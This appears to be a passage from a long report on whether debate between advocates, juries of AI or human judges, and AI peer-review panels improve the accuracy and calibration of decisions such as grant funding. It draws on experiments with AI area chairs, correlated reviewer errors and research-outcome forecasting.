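The prompt told the model to answer from its assigned perspective but to revise that perspective if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so it is hard to know why a model kept its view. It may have been following the first half of the instruction rather than failing to understand the arguments. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges given human-like profiles were 78.5% accurate after debate, which was better than people did. The two studies' results may differ because their instructions overrode what the models already knew to different degrees.

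### Several judges instead of one

A foundation could ask several officers to read the same two cases and vote. Kristin Witte, Konstantinos Voudouris and Elif Akata argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could make judge hacking harder, since an argument that exploits one judge's weakness may not work on another.

Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human participants into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate but never met. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. The researchers also weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, so that one judge with a confidence of 90 could outvote two at 40. The accuracy of weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest in any of the human experiments.

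After the debate, weighted voting was right in 47 of the 72 groups and simple voting in 45, an advantage of two groups. The significance tests compare votes before and after the debate, so they show that the debates helped the groups, but not that a group does better than a single judge.

A majority vote strengthens whatever tendency the voters share. If three independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 35%. In the experiment, weighted votes were right 86.1% of the time in groups where most members began with a true general belief, and 44.4% where most began with a false one. If a foundation's officers share a prejudice about a research method, having them vote won't correct it.

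Human judges who discussed the debate in small groups were no more accurate afterwards, but they were more confident. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1.

For AI judges, discussion helped only when the panel was diverse. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, though it is unclear which of the two helped. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. When such copies did not have to reach a consensus, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 17.7% of the time. Going from three judges to seven made no reliable difference to accuracy.

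### What to compare debate with

Debate looks best when compared with consultancy, partly because of how often the consultant argues for a falsehood. In the COVID-19 results, judges were right about 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and about 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood. An even mixture of the two gives about 61%, compared with 70% for debate.

If the consultant usually told the truth and judges responded to it in the same way, their accuracy would change as follows.

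| How often the consultant is right | Judge's accuracy after consultancy | Accuracy if the judge just accepts the consultant's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 61% | 50% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 75% | 80% |
| 90% | 79% | 90% |

Judges would be as accurate after consultancy as after debate if the consultant was right about 70% of the time, and more accurate if it was right more often. These figures are rough, because a consultant that chose its own answers would make its mistakes on the hardest claims, and judges who knew that it was usually right would probably trust it more. But Kenton and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they let the consultant choose. Weak judges were about as accurate as the consultant, and more accurate than after a debate.

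A consultant forced to lie half the time is still a useful worst case. When Kenton and colleagues' consultant chose the wrong answer, judges believed it as readily as when it chose the right one. Judges who heard a debate instead were misled much less often. The grant officer should therefore consider how likely her adviser is to mislead her. A staged debate may serve her less well than an honest specialist with a good record, but it offers some protection against a specialist she has no reason to trust.

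Carro and colleagues and Rahman and colleagues compared debate with an unaided judge by asking people for an answer before the debate. This shows whether people improved, but neither study had a group that simply thought about the question for a few more minutes and answered again. The consultancy groups are a partial check, since those people also answered twice and did not improve overall.

To test whether advocacy helps, the most important comparison is with a judge who gets the same evidence without the advocates. The debaters in the COVID-19 experiment cited scientific sources, but the researchers did not test whether people would have done as well by reading a neutral summary of those sources. Li Shi and colleagues came closer to this test in 2024 by comparing a debate among several AI-generated personas with an ordinary presentation of retrieved information. According to Carro and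 colleagues, the debate changed people's beliefs no more than the ordinary presentation did, although it gave some protection to people with a strong tendency towards bias. Because the study examined changes in belief, it does not show which method makes people more accurate.

If a neutral summary worked as well, the grant officer could ask one person to collect the relevant studies instead of using advocates. But she would then depend on that person to search for evidence on both sides, which is the problem Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates were meant to solve.

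### When the gains appear

Debate has helped most when judges lacked the advocates' knowledge but could understand it once they heard it. Carro and colleagues suggest that the gap in ability between judge and advocates should be neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close in ability to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, and the small open models may have been too weak to assess its arguments. Human judges don't fully fit this account. They probably knew less about the topics than even the small models, since they started near 50% and the models near 70%, yet they gained more. Lacking knowledge seems to handicap a judge less than favouring whichever argument came first.

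Debate may also help judges more when they are less sure beforehand. In the COVID-19 experiment, judges who began with a confidence below 40 were right 76.7% of the time after debate and 56.4% after consultancy. Among those who began above 70, the difference was much smaller (70.7% after debate and 63.4% after consultancy). Carro and colleagues also found that less confident people gained more, by about 4 points, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

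Debate helped in different ways in the two experiments. With COVID-19, where many participants had firm opinions, its main advantage over consultancy was that fewer people abandoned a right answer. Debate was not significantly better at correcting wrong answers, and among the most confident judges it corrected 33.3% of them, compared with 41.9% for consultancy. With the unfamiliar technologies, people who read a debate switched from a wrong answer to a right one more than twice as often as they did the reverse. For an officer who already has strong views about a field, an opponent may therefore mainly stop a persuasive applicant from talking her out of a sound judgement. An opponent could do more to change her mind on a subject that is new to her.

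Calibration has improved under narrower conditions than accuracy has. Koriat and colleagues improved it by having people look for reasons against their own answers. The debate studies found better calibration mainly in comparison with consultancy, which makes people more confident whether or not they are right. Carro and colleagues compared people's judgements after debate with their own earlier ones, and in the combined sample the gap between confidence and accuracy stayed about the same. An officer who feels 85% sure after hearing both specialists should probably write down a lower number, and she could use her record on past projects to work out how much lower.

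## Whether the judge weighs the arguments or counts them

Suppose the grant officer hires four specialists instead of two. Three advise against the project in general terms, and the fourth supports it with a detailed report. She could weigh the arguments or side with the majority.

Counting the specialists' votes makes sense if the judge can't follow their arguments and they work independently. But if three oppose the proposal and one supports it, and the three all took their view from the same article, she has only one opinion on each side. The vote is three to one either way, so she would have to read the reports to find out whether the opponents worked independently.

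Researchers can study both problems by having AI models play the reviewers and the area chair. The researchers can then rewrite the reviews and rerun the decision, which a real conference makes only once per paper.

### Changing the reviews but not the paper

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, took 119 ICLR submissions whose reviewers had split three to one. They kept the scores and had a model write new reviews, either specific ones that cited particular content in the paper or generic ones that followed a template. The two kinds were almost equally long, but a model that rated them blind gave the specific reviews 5.0 out of 5 for specificity and the generic ones 2.8. In one version of each case the majority's reviews were the specific ones, and in the other the lone dissenter's was.

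An AI area chair read the paper, the reviews and the author's rebuttal, and wrote a recommendation. An AI program chair then read all of this and made the final decision. When the styles were swapped, the decision stayed the same in 691 of 711 pairs. This suggests vote counting, but the majority usually agreed with ICLR's decision, so the models may have reached the same view by reading the paper.

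To separate the two explanations, Xie and colleagues made up the votes as well. They took 118 other submissions that ICLR had accepted or rejected by clear margins, and changed the reviews while keeping the paper and the rebuttal the same. In the control version, three specific reviews supported ICLR's decision and one generic review opposed it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews opposed the decision and one specific review supported it.

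The program chairs reached ICLR's decision 99% of the time with the control reviews, and followed the generic majority 48% of the time with the adversarial reviews.

| Model playing the chairs | Followed the generic majority | Followed it after reading a list of the role's duties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 30% |
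| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 27% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 33% |
| All eight | 48% | 28% |

ICLR's decision is only a reference point, so these percentages are not error rates. The NeurIPS experiments showed how often a second committee would decide differently, and a model that rejects a paper ICLR accepted may have found a real flaw in it.

Xie and colleagues therefore also had the models decide from the paper alone. The models disagreed with ICLR 31% of the time, so the adversarial reviews added 17 percentage points. Claude Opus 5 followed the generic majority no more often than its own reading of the papers would predict. GLM-5.3 went from 24% to 71%, although it ranked third of the eight models on an index of general ability.

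When the researchers removed every number from the reviews, majority following fell by only 3 points, so the models weren't averaging the scores. The number of reviewers on each side mattered more. In a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the chairs followed a generic majority 28% of the time when it was two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

The models did respond to detail when the votes were even. With two specific reviews against two generic ones, the chairs sided with the specific pair 86% of the time if it supported ICLR's decision and 51% if it opposed it. From the paper alone, they would have reached those verdicts 69% and 31% of the time. Specific reviews therefore moved the chairs by 17 points when they supported the decision and 20 when they opposed it. This is better than counting, but the models may have found the details persuasive without checking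 whether they were right.

### Telling the judge to weigh the arguments

Under the list of duties, the area chair had to go by the quality of the evidence instead of the votes and address serious objections from the minority. The program chair had to overrule any recommendation that merely tallied votes. With these instructions, the chairs followed the generic majority 28% of the time, slightly less often than they disagreed with ICLR when judging from the paper alone (34%).

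The instructions made the chairs less responsive to good reviews as well as weak ones. In the control version, agreement with the well-argued majority fell from 99% to 91%. If ICLR's decisions were all correct, the instructions would prevent 20 errors per 100 adversarial cases and cause 8 per 100 control cases, so they would reduce errors overall only if more than about 29% of cases had a misguided majority of this kind.

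Adding a second judge helped little. Without the list of duties, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 adversarial cases. It still agreed in 891 of 939 when instructed to decide independently.

In a typical run the chairs opened every file, so they had not skipped the reading. In a related experiment, *PaperAnchor* (2026) also found a gap between what AI reviewers mention and what affects their scores. The researchers inserted into each paper five numbers that contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the errors lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the three models, that was less than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. A reviewer can quote a number without noticing that it is wrong, much as some judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments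 summarised a critique without checking it.

### Facts that the judge can look up

The models did far better when they could settle a point by checking a record. In another part of their study, Xie and colleagues had the same eight models write rulings in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers planted a false procedural fact in one side's argument, most often about what the lower court had decided. The models could also read the case record, which gave the correct version.

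Only 2.9% of the 3,832 rulings repeated the false fact as true. The true share may be lower, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of 15 sampled rulings that the scoring model had put in this category. Telling the models their duties made little difference to how often they repeated the false fact, but it raised the share of rulings that explicitly corrected it from 9% to 25%.

The models may have remembered these cases from training instead of checking the record. They were also instructed to state the lower court's holding first, which directed their attention to where most of the errors were. The false facts were simple, too, and a model that catches them might still accept a bad legal argument.

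A third test required the models to pass on evidence without distorting it. Each model played the chair of a UK parliamentary committee and wrote a report from witnesses' written submissions. The researchers had added two limitations, such as a small sample or a restricted time period, to one claim by each of two witnesses. When the reports cited such a claim, they left out both limitations 47% of the time, or 33% when the model had read its list of duties. The exact rate is uncertain, because three human annotators who labelled a sample put it at between 14% and 85%.

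A summary of this kind could easily make the grant officer overconfident. If a specialist writes that a method worked in a pilot with 12 participants, and an AI assistant tells the officer only that the method works, she loses the information she needs to set her probability. She should ask for the original sentence, especially when the claim would change her decision.

### Testing each objection before the verdict

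Another approach is to examine each objection before anyone gives a verdict. *ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) used gpt-oss-120b to review 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025 under several personas. The "permissive" persona leaned towards acceptance and the "critical" one towards rejection, while others concentrated on theory, experiments or clear writing.

The permissive persona's verdicts matched ICLR's decisions 46.8% of the time, and the critical persona's 53.6%. Accepting every paper in the sample would have matched 45.5% of the decisions, and rejecting every paper 54.5%. So each persona's verdicts were almost useless on their own, as expected from advocates with assigned sides.

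An AI meta-reviewer then read all the reviews and a rebuttal by an AI author. It checked the reviewers' claims against the paper and a summary of related work, discarded the unsupported ones, and weighted the rest by importance. Its verdicts matched ICLR's 81.8% of the time, compared with 75.1% for a majority vote of the same personas and 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

The difference of 6.7 points suggests that a judge can learn more from the content of reviews than from the reviewers' votes. How much the opposed personas contributed is unclear, because the meta-reviewer could have drawn on its own reading of the paper and its accuracy depended heavily on which reviewers were on the panel. Its accuracy was 74.8% with only the three best personas, and adding a baseline reviewer to those three lowered it to 61.2%.

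The rebuttals seem to have made the individual reviewers' judgements worse. When the three best personas could read the author's reply and respond to it, their F1 scores fell by 5 to 10 points. They may have abandoned sound judgements because the reply was fluent.

Rebuttals were more useful in Zou, Ansari and colleagues' *DIAGPaper* (2026), a system in which each AI reviewer looks for a particular type of weakness, such as an unrepresentative dataset. An AI author contests one objection at a time, searching the paper for evidence against it, and argues with the reviewer for up to three rounds. The system then scores how valid the objection is and how well the paper's text supports it, and drops the objection if the combined score is too low.

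On average, about 40% of objections survived. For one paper on language models for antibodies, 14 of 36 did. A reviewer had objected that this paper did not try other ways of training the model. The author replied that the paper explained and tested its choice, and that not trying every alternative isn't a design flaw. The objection scored 0.32, below the cut-off of 0.4.

Zou and colleagues compared the surviving objections with criticisms that area chairs had marked as valid across 100 papers. Removing the author's rebuttals lowered the F1 score from 50.2 to 45.2, a larger drop than removing any other part of the system caused. The rebuttals therefore seem to have removed more bad objections than good ones. A case for debate needs rebuttals to have this effect, as the earlier example of the critic who always finds a flaw showed.

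The two systems may have produced different results because DIAGPaper's rebuttals could only remove or refine specific objections, while the reviewers in ReviewerToo could change their whole verdict after reading a general reply. The researchers also measured different things, so this explanation needs a direct test.

DIAGPaper still made many objections that were true but unreasonable. 71.4% of its failures were demands for something beyond the scope of the paper, such as large extra experiments. An author can refute a false claim by quoting the paper but can't prove that way that an extra experiment is unnecessary, so someone still has to decide how much the objection matters.

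### How many opinions eight AI reviewers provide

Checking objections can't reveal a flaw that nobody mentioned. If the grant officer's specialists all miss the same flaw, she could weigh their arguments perfectly and still make the wrong decision.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei, Mueller and colleagues, December 2026) tested panels of up to eight AI reviewers on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The models came from different families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as well as other humans' did, and Kimi K3's agreed most closely. But a panel of eight scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

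A short calculation shows why correlation matters so much. Suppose each reviewer's error has variance σ², and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two reviewers' errors. When n reviewers' scores are averaged, the variance of the error is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

Adding reviewers shrinks only the second term. With eight reviewers and a correlation of 0.3, the variance is

σ² × (0.3 + 0.7 / 8) = 0.39σ²

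Independent reviewers would bring it down to σ²/8, or about 0.13σ². Eight correlated reviewers are therefore worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent ones.

| Correlation between reviewers' errors | Variance of the average of eight (σ² = 1) | Independent reviewers that eight are worth | Independent reviewers that any number are worth, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 8.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
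| 0.2 | 0.30 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.39 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 2.1 | 2.5 |

Human reviewers also share some errors, so a comparison between models and people has to account for the correlation of errors within each group. If all reviewers are equally accurate alone, and the correlation is 0.1 for people and 0.3 for models, eight models are equivalent to about 3.1 people. If the correlation for models is 0.4, they are equivalent to about 2.4. These correlations are illustrative, but they are in the ratio that Wei and colleagues found and give results close to theirs.

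Someone who ignores the correlation will be overconfident. Suppose a foundation funds every project whose true quality is above 6 out of 10, and a typical reviewer's score is off by 2 points. Eight AI reviewers give a project an average of 7. If their errors were independent, the average would typically be off by 0.7 points, and the officer could be about 92% sure that the project was above the line. With a correlation of 0.3, it is typically off by 1.2 points, and she should be only about 79% sure. (This assumes that errors follow a bell curve and that she had no prior view of the project's quality.)

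### What discussion does to shared errors

Wei and colleagues also had the AI reviewers go through a rebuttal, a discussion and an area chair's decision. The reviewers' scores converged, but their shared errors remained. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) reports that reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but not closer to human ratings. Similarly, members of human grant panels agreed more with one another after discussion, but no more with other panels.

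In a separate test, nine AI models each judged the papers. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. If nine independent judges each disagreed with the conference 30% of the time, they would all disagree with it on the same paper only about once in 50,000 papers. Judges who read the same documents can't be expected to be fully independent, but the higher rate with AI reviews suggests that those reviews pushed the judges toward the same decisions. Voting would not have helped, for the same reason that it didn't help debate judges who shared a false belief.

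Human judgements are again the reference and may be wrong. When all the models disagree with the human reviewers, the study counts this as a shared error, even if the models identified something the reviewers missed. The finding that eight models together missed 33–47% of the weaknesses people had raised has the same limitation, because it gives the models no credit for valid weaknesses that only they found.

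Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more diverse models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores. One likely reason is that telling a reviewer to disagree changes what it says without giving it new knowledge. Similarly, assigning one model to attack a proposal and another to defend it stops them from simply agreeing, but neither will point out a flaw that both miss.

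The models complement one another better when the task is to find specific mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that combining more AI reviews, up to six, kept increasing the number of planted contradictions caught, although the second review added the most.

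If only one reviewer finds a mistake, it still appears in a combined list, but that reviewer can change an average score only slightly. This helps explain why a panel can be good at finding errors and poor at scoring. However, a combined list also includes every reviewer's false alarms, which Litvak did not count. The officer would need a way to test each item, such as the rebuttals in DIAGPaper.

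### Good reviewers and poor panels

These results seem to conflict with the strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewing. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, October 2026) compared AI reviews with 134 human reviews of 124 papers. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before authors submit them to journals. These reviews set a high standard, since 88% of the authors who answered a survey rated theirs as high or very high in quality.

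Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper, in one condition with the same guidelines as the human experts and no other tools. GPT-5.5 then compared the reviews without knowing who had written them. *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 chose the AI review every time. Since AI judges may favour AI writing, King and Worthington also asked three former journal editors, who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements. The AI reviews made incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones and cited no fabricated sources. The AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in an AI style.

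The results are convincing for the task of helping authors improve a paper. The service tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether the paper suits a particular journal, so the comparison doesn't show who would make better acceptance decisions. King and Worthington also used only one AI review per paper in each condition, so their experiment could not have detected that eight such reviewers would make the same mistakes. They did not measure the collective consequences of switching to AI reviewers.

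An AI reviewer can be better than a human at scoring papers while a panel of AI reviewers is worse. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) gives some evidence for the first claim. It measures how well one reviewer's rating of an ICLR paper correlates with the average rating from two other human reviewers. The correlation was 0.25 for a human reviewer, and the median across twenty AI models was 0.35.

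Suppose a model's errors have a variance of 0.7 and a person's have a variance of 1, and that errors correlate at 0.3 between models and 0.1 between people.

| Number of reviewers | Variance of the average error, human panel | Variance of the average error, AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 0.10 | 0.21 |

One model does better than one person, and three models do slightly better than three people. Panels of four people and four models are about equal, with a variance of 0.33, and eight people do better than eight models. A panel of two people and two models has a lower variance than either panel of four, at 0.29, if the correlation between a person's errors and a model's is only 0.1. A foundation that already has several AI reports would probably gain more from adding one human reader than from adding another model.

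Progress in AI won't necessarily make panels more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore write better reviews but still provide fewer separate opinions than their number suggests.

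*Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* points out that human reviewers who all read the same AI report may also copy its mistakes and overlook the same problems, and suggests giving the report to only one of them. The grant officer could give an AI report to one of her two specialists, who would then have help in finding flaws. The other's opinion would remain independent, unless that specialist had privately asked the same model.

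## What a judgement of a proposal can be calibrated against

In most debate experiments, the experimenters know the answers, but the grant officer has no answer to check against when she puts a project's chance of success at 80%. Before anyone can say whether her 80% is well calibrated, she has to decide what will count as success and who will check.

### What could count as being right

The project's own result seems the natural standard for calibrating a judgement of a proposal. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tried this with AI agents. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed 415 small experiments. For each experiment, the agent chose a measurement, set a threshold and stated the probability that the result would pass. Other AI models then attempted all the experiments.

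Four of the proposals tested the same idea, and AI reviewers thought that all four results supported it. Three had set the threshold for success at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 points and failed. Whether a project succeeds therefore depends partly on how cautiously the applicant set the target, and a foundation that favours proposals that are likely to succeed will encourage easy targets.

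A good idea can also fail because somebody carries it out badly. This may matter little for small, precise experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), two models implemented the same 66 ideas and got nearly the same results for 58 of them. A two-year project, by contrast, leaves much more to the people running it.

Replication by another team is better evidence that a finding is true, but it may take years or never happen. Researchers choose which findings to repeat, and a project that never produced a finding gives them nothing to replicate.

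Citations are easy to count, but they measure attention and miss a paper's use in industry or public policy. Journal rank is another available measure. Reinstein, Klotzbücher and Zhang (2025), in *Comparing LLM and human reviews of social science research*, plan to use it while noting that it isn't a paper's "true quality". Journal rank mostly reflects what other reviewers thought, and a second committee's verdict has the same weakness.

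The remaining option is a panel of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used one because much AI safety research has no result that anyone could check. Ten researchers scored 135 AI-written proposals. Four of them read each proposal, first alone and then in two pairs that discussed their disagreements. A researcher's preference between two proposals matched the other pair's preference 53% of the time before the discussions, which is about chance, and 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion.

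Baig and colleagues then kept 92 comparisons in which a confident researcher had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with about 77% of these, and the best AI model, Claude Fable 5, with 60%. Filtering makes the standard more reliable but also removes the close decisions, where the grant officer most needs help.

### Whether reviewers' scores predict later success

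Seven years after the 2014 NeurIPS conference, Cortes and Lawrence counted the citations to the 414 papers it had accepted. The reviewers' scores barely correlated with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 of 1,264 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were better at recognising weak papers than strong ones. Even so, one rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

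*Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) offers a simpler explanation for the low correlation between scores and citations among accepted papers. The conference had already removed most papers with low scores, which narrowed the range of scores and so weakened the correlation. If scores and citations follow bell curves and correlate at 0.3 across all submissions, and a conference accepts the top quarter, the correlation would be about 0.22 among rejected papers and 0.15 among accepted ones. The figure for rejected papers matches what Cortes and Lawrence found, but 0.15 is about two standard errors above their 0.05 for accepted papers. The narrower range of scores therefore probably explains some, but not all, of the difference.

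The reviewers' confidence predicted citations better than their scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts citations. If so, a grant officer may learn more from a specialist's confidence about how well the applicant writes than about whether the method will work.

The evidence on grants is similar. In 2015, Danielle Li and Leila Agha analysed more than 130,000 grants that the US National Institutes of Health had funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores consistently led to more publications and citations. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) replied that many of those grants had scores too poor to win funding today. It re-analysed the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles and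 found that the score accounted for only about 1% of the variation in citations. If someone picked one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations at all.

The two analyses don't really conflict. Reviewers can separate strong applications from poor ones, as Fang and colleagues accept, but review scores are poor predictors of which strong applications will do best. The small remaining correlation may be partly due to timing. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so later grants tended to have both better scores and more citations.

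Both analyses cover only funded grants, because a project that never happened has no papers to count. The grant officer likewise will see how her chosen projects turn out, but not whether she was right to reject the others. Fang and colleagues suggest saving reviewers' time by having them identify the top 20% of applications and letting the NIH choose among those by lottery. This would also help with calibration, because the funder would see the outcomes of a random sample of good applications, not just of its favourites.

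### Correcting harsh and lenient reviewers

Conferences that "calibrate" their reviewers don't use outcomes at all. The simplest correction compares each reviewer's scores with other reviewers' scores for the same papers and subtracts the average difference. Ding and colleagues describe a common extension:

score = a × true quality + b + noise

Here b is the reviewer's leniency and a is how much the score changes with quality. A conference that knew both could subtract b from the score and divide the result by a. Another approach uses only each reviewer's ranking of the papers, which loses any information about how far apart the papers are.

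Reviewers read too few papers for a conference to estimate their leniency or harshness accurately. In Cortes and Lawrence's figures for 2014, a typical reviewer's leniency or harshness moved scores by about half a point on a ten-point scale. Most reviewers had four papers. If a conference compared those four scores with two other reviews of each paper, ordinary differences of opinion would typically make the reviewer look about 0.7 points too harsh or too lenient. A careful method therefore corrects for only part of a reviewer's apparent harshness or leniency. John Langford, a program chair of ICML in 2012, tried correcting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful". Corrections can also reveal who reviewed a paper. If a conference publishes its scores and accepts one paper over another with a higher score, readers can guess that a strict reviewer read the accepted paper.

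Even a perfect correction would leave any bias that all the reviewers share, and a corrected score of 7 would still not be a probability. To turn it into one, somebody has to look up how often past proposals that scored 7 succeeded.

Forecasters correct miscalibrated probabilities by fitting a curve that converts stated probabilities into observed frequencies, a method called Platt scaling. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it reduced the calibration error of Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts from 0.104 to 0.034 without changing how well the model ranked likely events above unlikely ones. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model, asked whether cancer trials would finish, answered exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 it would have scored by giving every trial the average completion rate.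 Platt scaling improved the score to 0.148.

### Predicting research results with AI

Testing machine learning ideas takes relatively few resources, so researchers can check forecasts about them in large numbers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two published ideas had performed better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 performed close to chance at first, but was right 77% of the time after they trained it on 6,000 earlier pairs. On 45 difficult pairs, their full system got 64.4% right, while the majority vote of five experts got 48.9%.

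The experts agreed with their own majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected from five people tossing coins. A foundation that used such a panel as its standard of truth would be calibrating its officer's judgement against something close to noise. However, the sample was only 45 pairs, so the experts may be better than this result suggests.

Kanke's agents forecast their own experiments. The last column of the table gives the Brier score each agent would have had if it had given its overall pass rate as every forecast, though it could have known that rate only in hindsight.

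| Model that proposed the experiments | Share that passed | Brier score of its forecasts | Brier score for always stating that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 20% | 0.120 | 0.160 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29% | 0.251 | 0.206 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30% | 0.169 | 0.210 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 38% | 0.189 | 0.236 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48% | 0.199 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 55% | 0.222 | 0.248 |

Every model except GPT-6 Luna could tell, to some extent, which of its experiments would pass. On average, the two Claude models stated probabilities that were too low, and the other four stated ones that were too high. A low pass rate didn't mean that a model's ideas were bad, since GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set stricter tests and together proposed two thirds of the experiments that reviewers thought were not obvious and went beyond the original paper.

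The agents had read the code and searched the literature, but their forecasts were no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the short proposals. This is mildly encouraging for the grant officer, since an applicant's inside knowledge may be less of an advantage than it seems.

Bansal and colleagues asked models to predict the size of each idea's effect instead of a probability. Across 269 ideas, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted correctly whether the idea would help or hurt 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in results. Their figures imply that when Opus predicted a change of 1 unit, the average change was about 0.8, so its predictions were slightly too bold. They conclude that all five models they tested underestimate large changes. When an idea changed the score by 2 units, for example, Opus had predicted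 about 1.2. But any forecaster who can't be sure which ideas will have large effects ought to make moderate predictions, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would underestimate the largest changes.

Past results seem to improve forecasts a lot. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), which drew on more than 2,600 experimental records, knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the correlation between predicted and actual rankings by 0.27. This gain could be larger than that from a different model or more reasoning. A foundation that wants better forecasts might therefore start by showing its officers how similar projects turned out.

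### Arguing both sides before forecasting

Koriat and colleagues' volunteers were better calibrated when they wrote down reasons against their answers. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested similar instructions on AI models, using 100 questions about real events such as elections and share prices. Asking for pros and cons improved the Brier score by 0.009, and asking the model to simulate a debate improved it by 0.003. A longer prompt that weighed the case for "yes" against the case for "no" made it worse by 0.004. None of these changes was statistically significant. Asking the models to start from how often similar events had happened improved the score by 0.011, but this was significant only in a simpler analysis. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning made the score clearly worse, by 0.03.

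These are older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model that lists pros and cons also has no opponent to catch its mistakes. There may also have been little overconfidence to remove. Without special instructions, the forecasts were on average only 13 points from 50%, whereas Koriat and colleagues' volunteers were often far too sure.

In half of the runs in Kanke's experiment, two copies of a model drafted experiments, another copy criticised them, and a fourth chose the final five and made the forecasts. These teams stated lower probabilities than single agents did, but they also set stricter tests, so lower forecasts were appropriate. We therefore can't tell from them whether the critic made the teams better calibrated.

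### When good proposals are rare

A judge can be perfectly calibrated in an experiment and overconfident at work. Suppose a certain kind of supporting argument survives criticism for 80% of good proposals and 20% of bad ones, so it is four times likelier for a good proposal. The rule for updating on it is

odds after the argument = odds before × 4

If half of all proposals are good, the odds rise from 1:1 to 4:1, a probability of 80%. If only 20% are good, they rise from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The table shows the same calculation as counts out of 100 proposals.

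| Good proposals among the 100 | Good ones with the argument | Bad ones with the argument | Chance that a proposal with the argument is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 31% |

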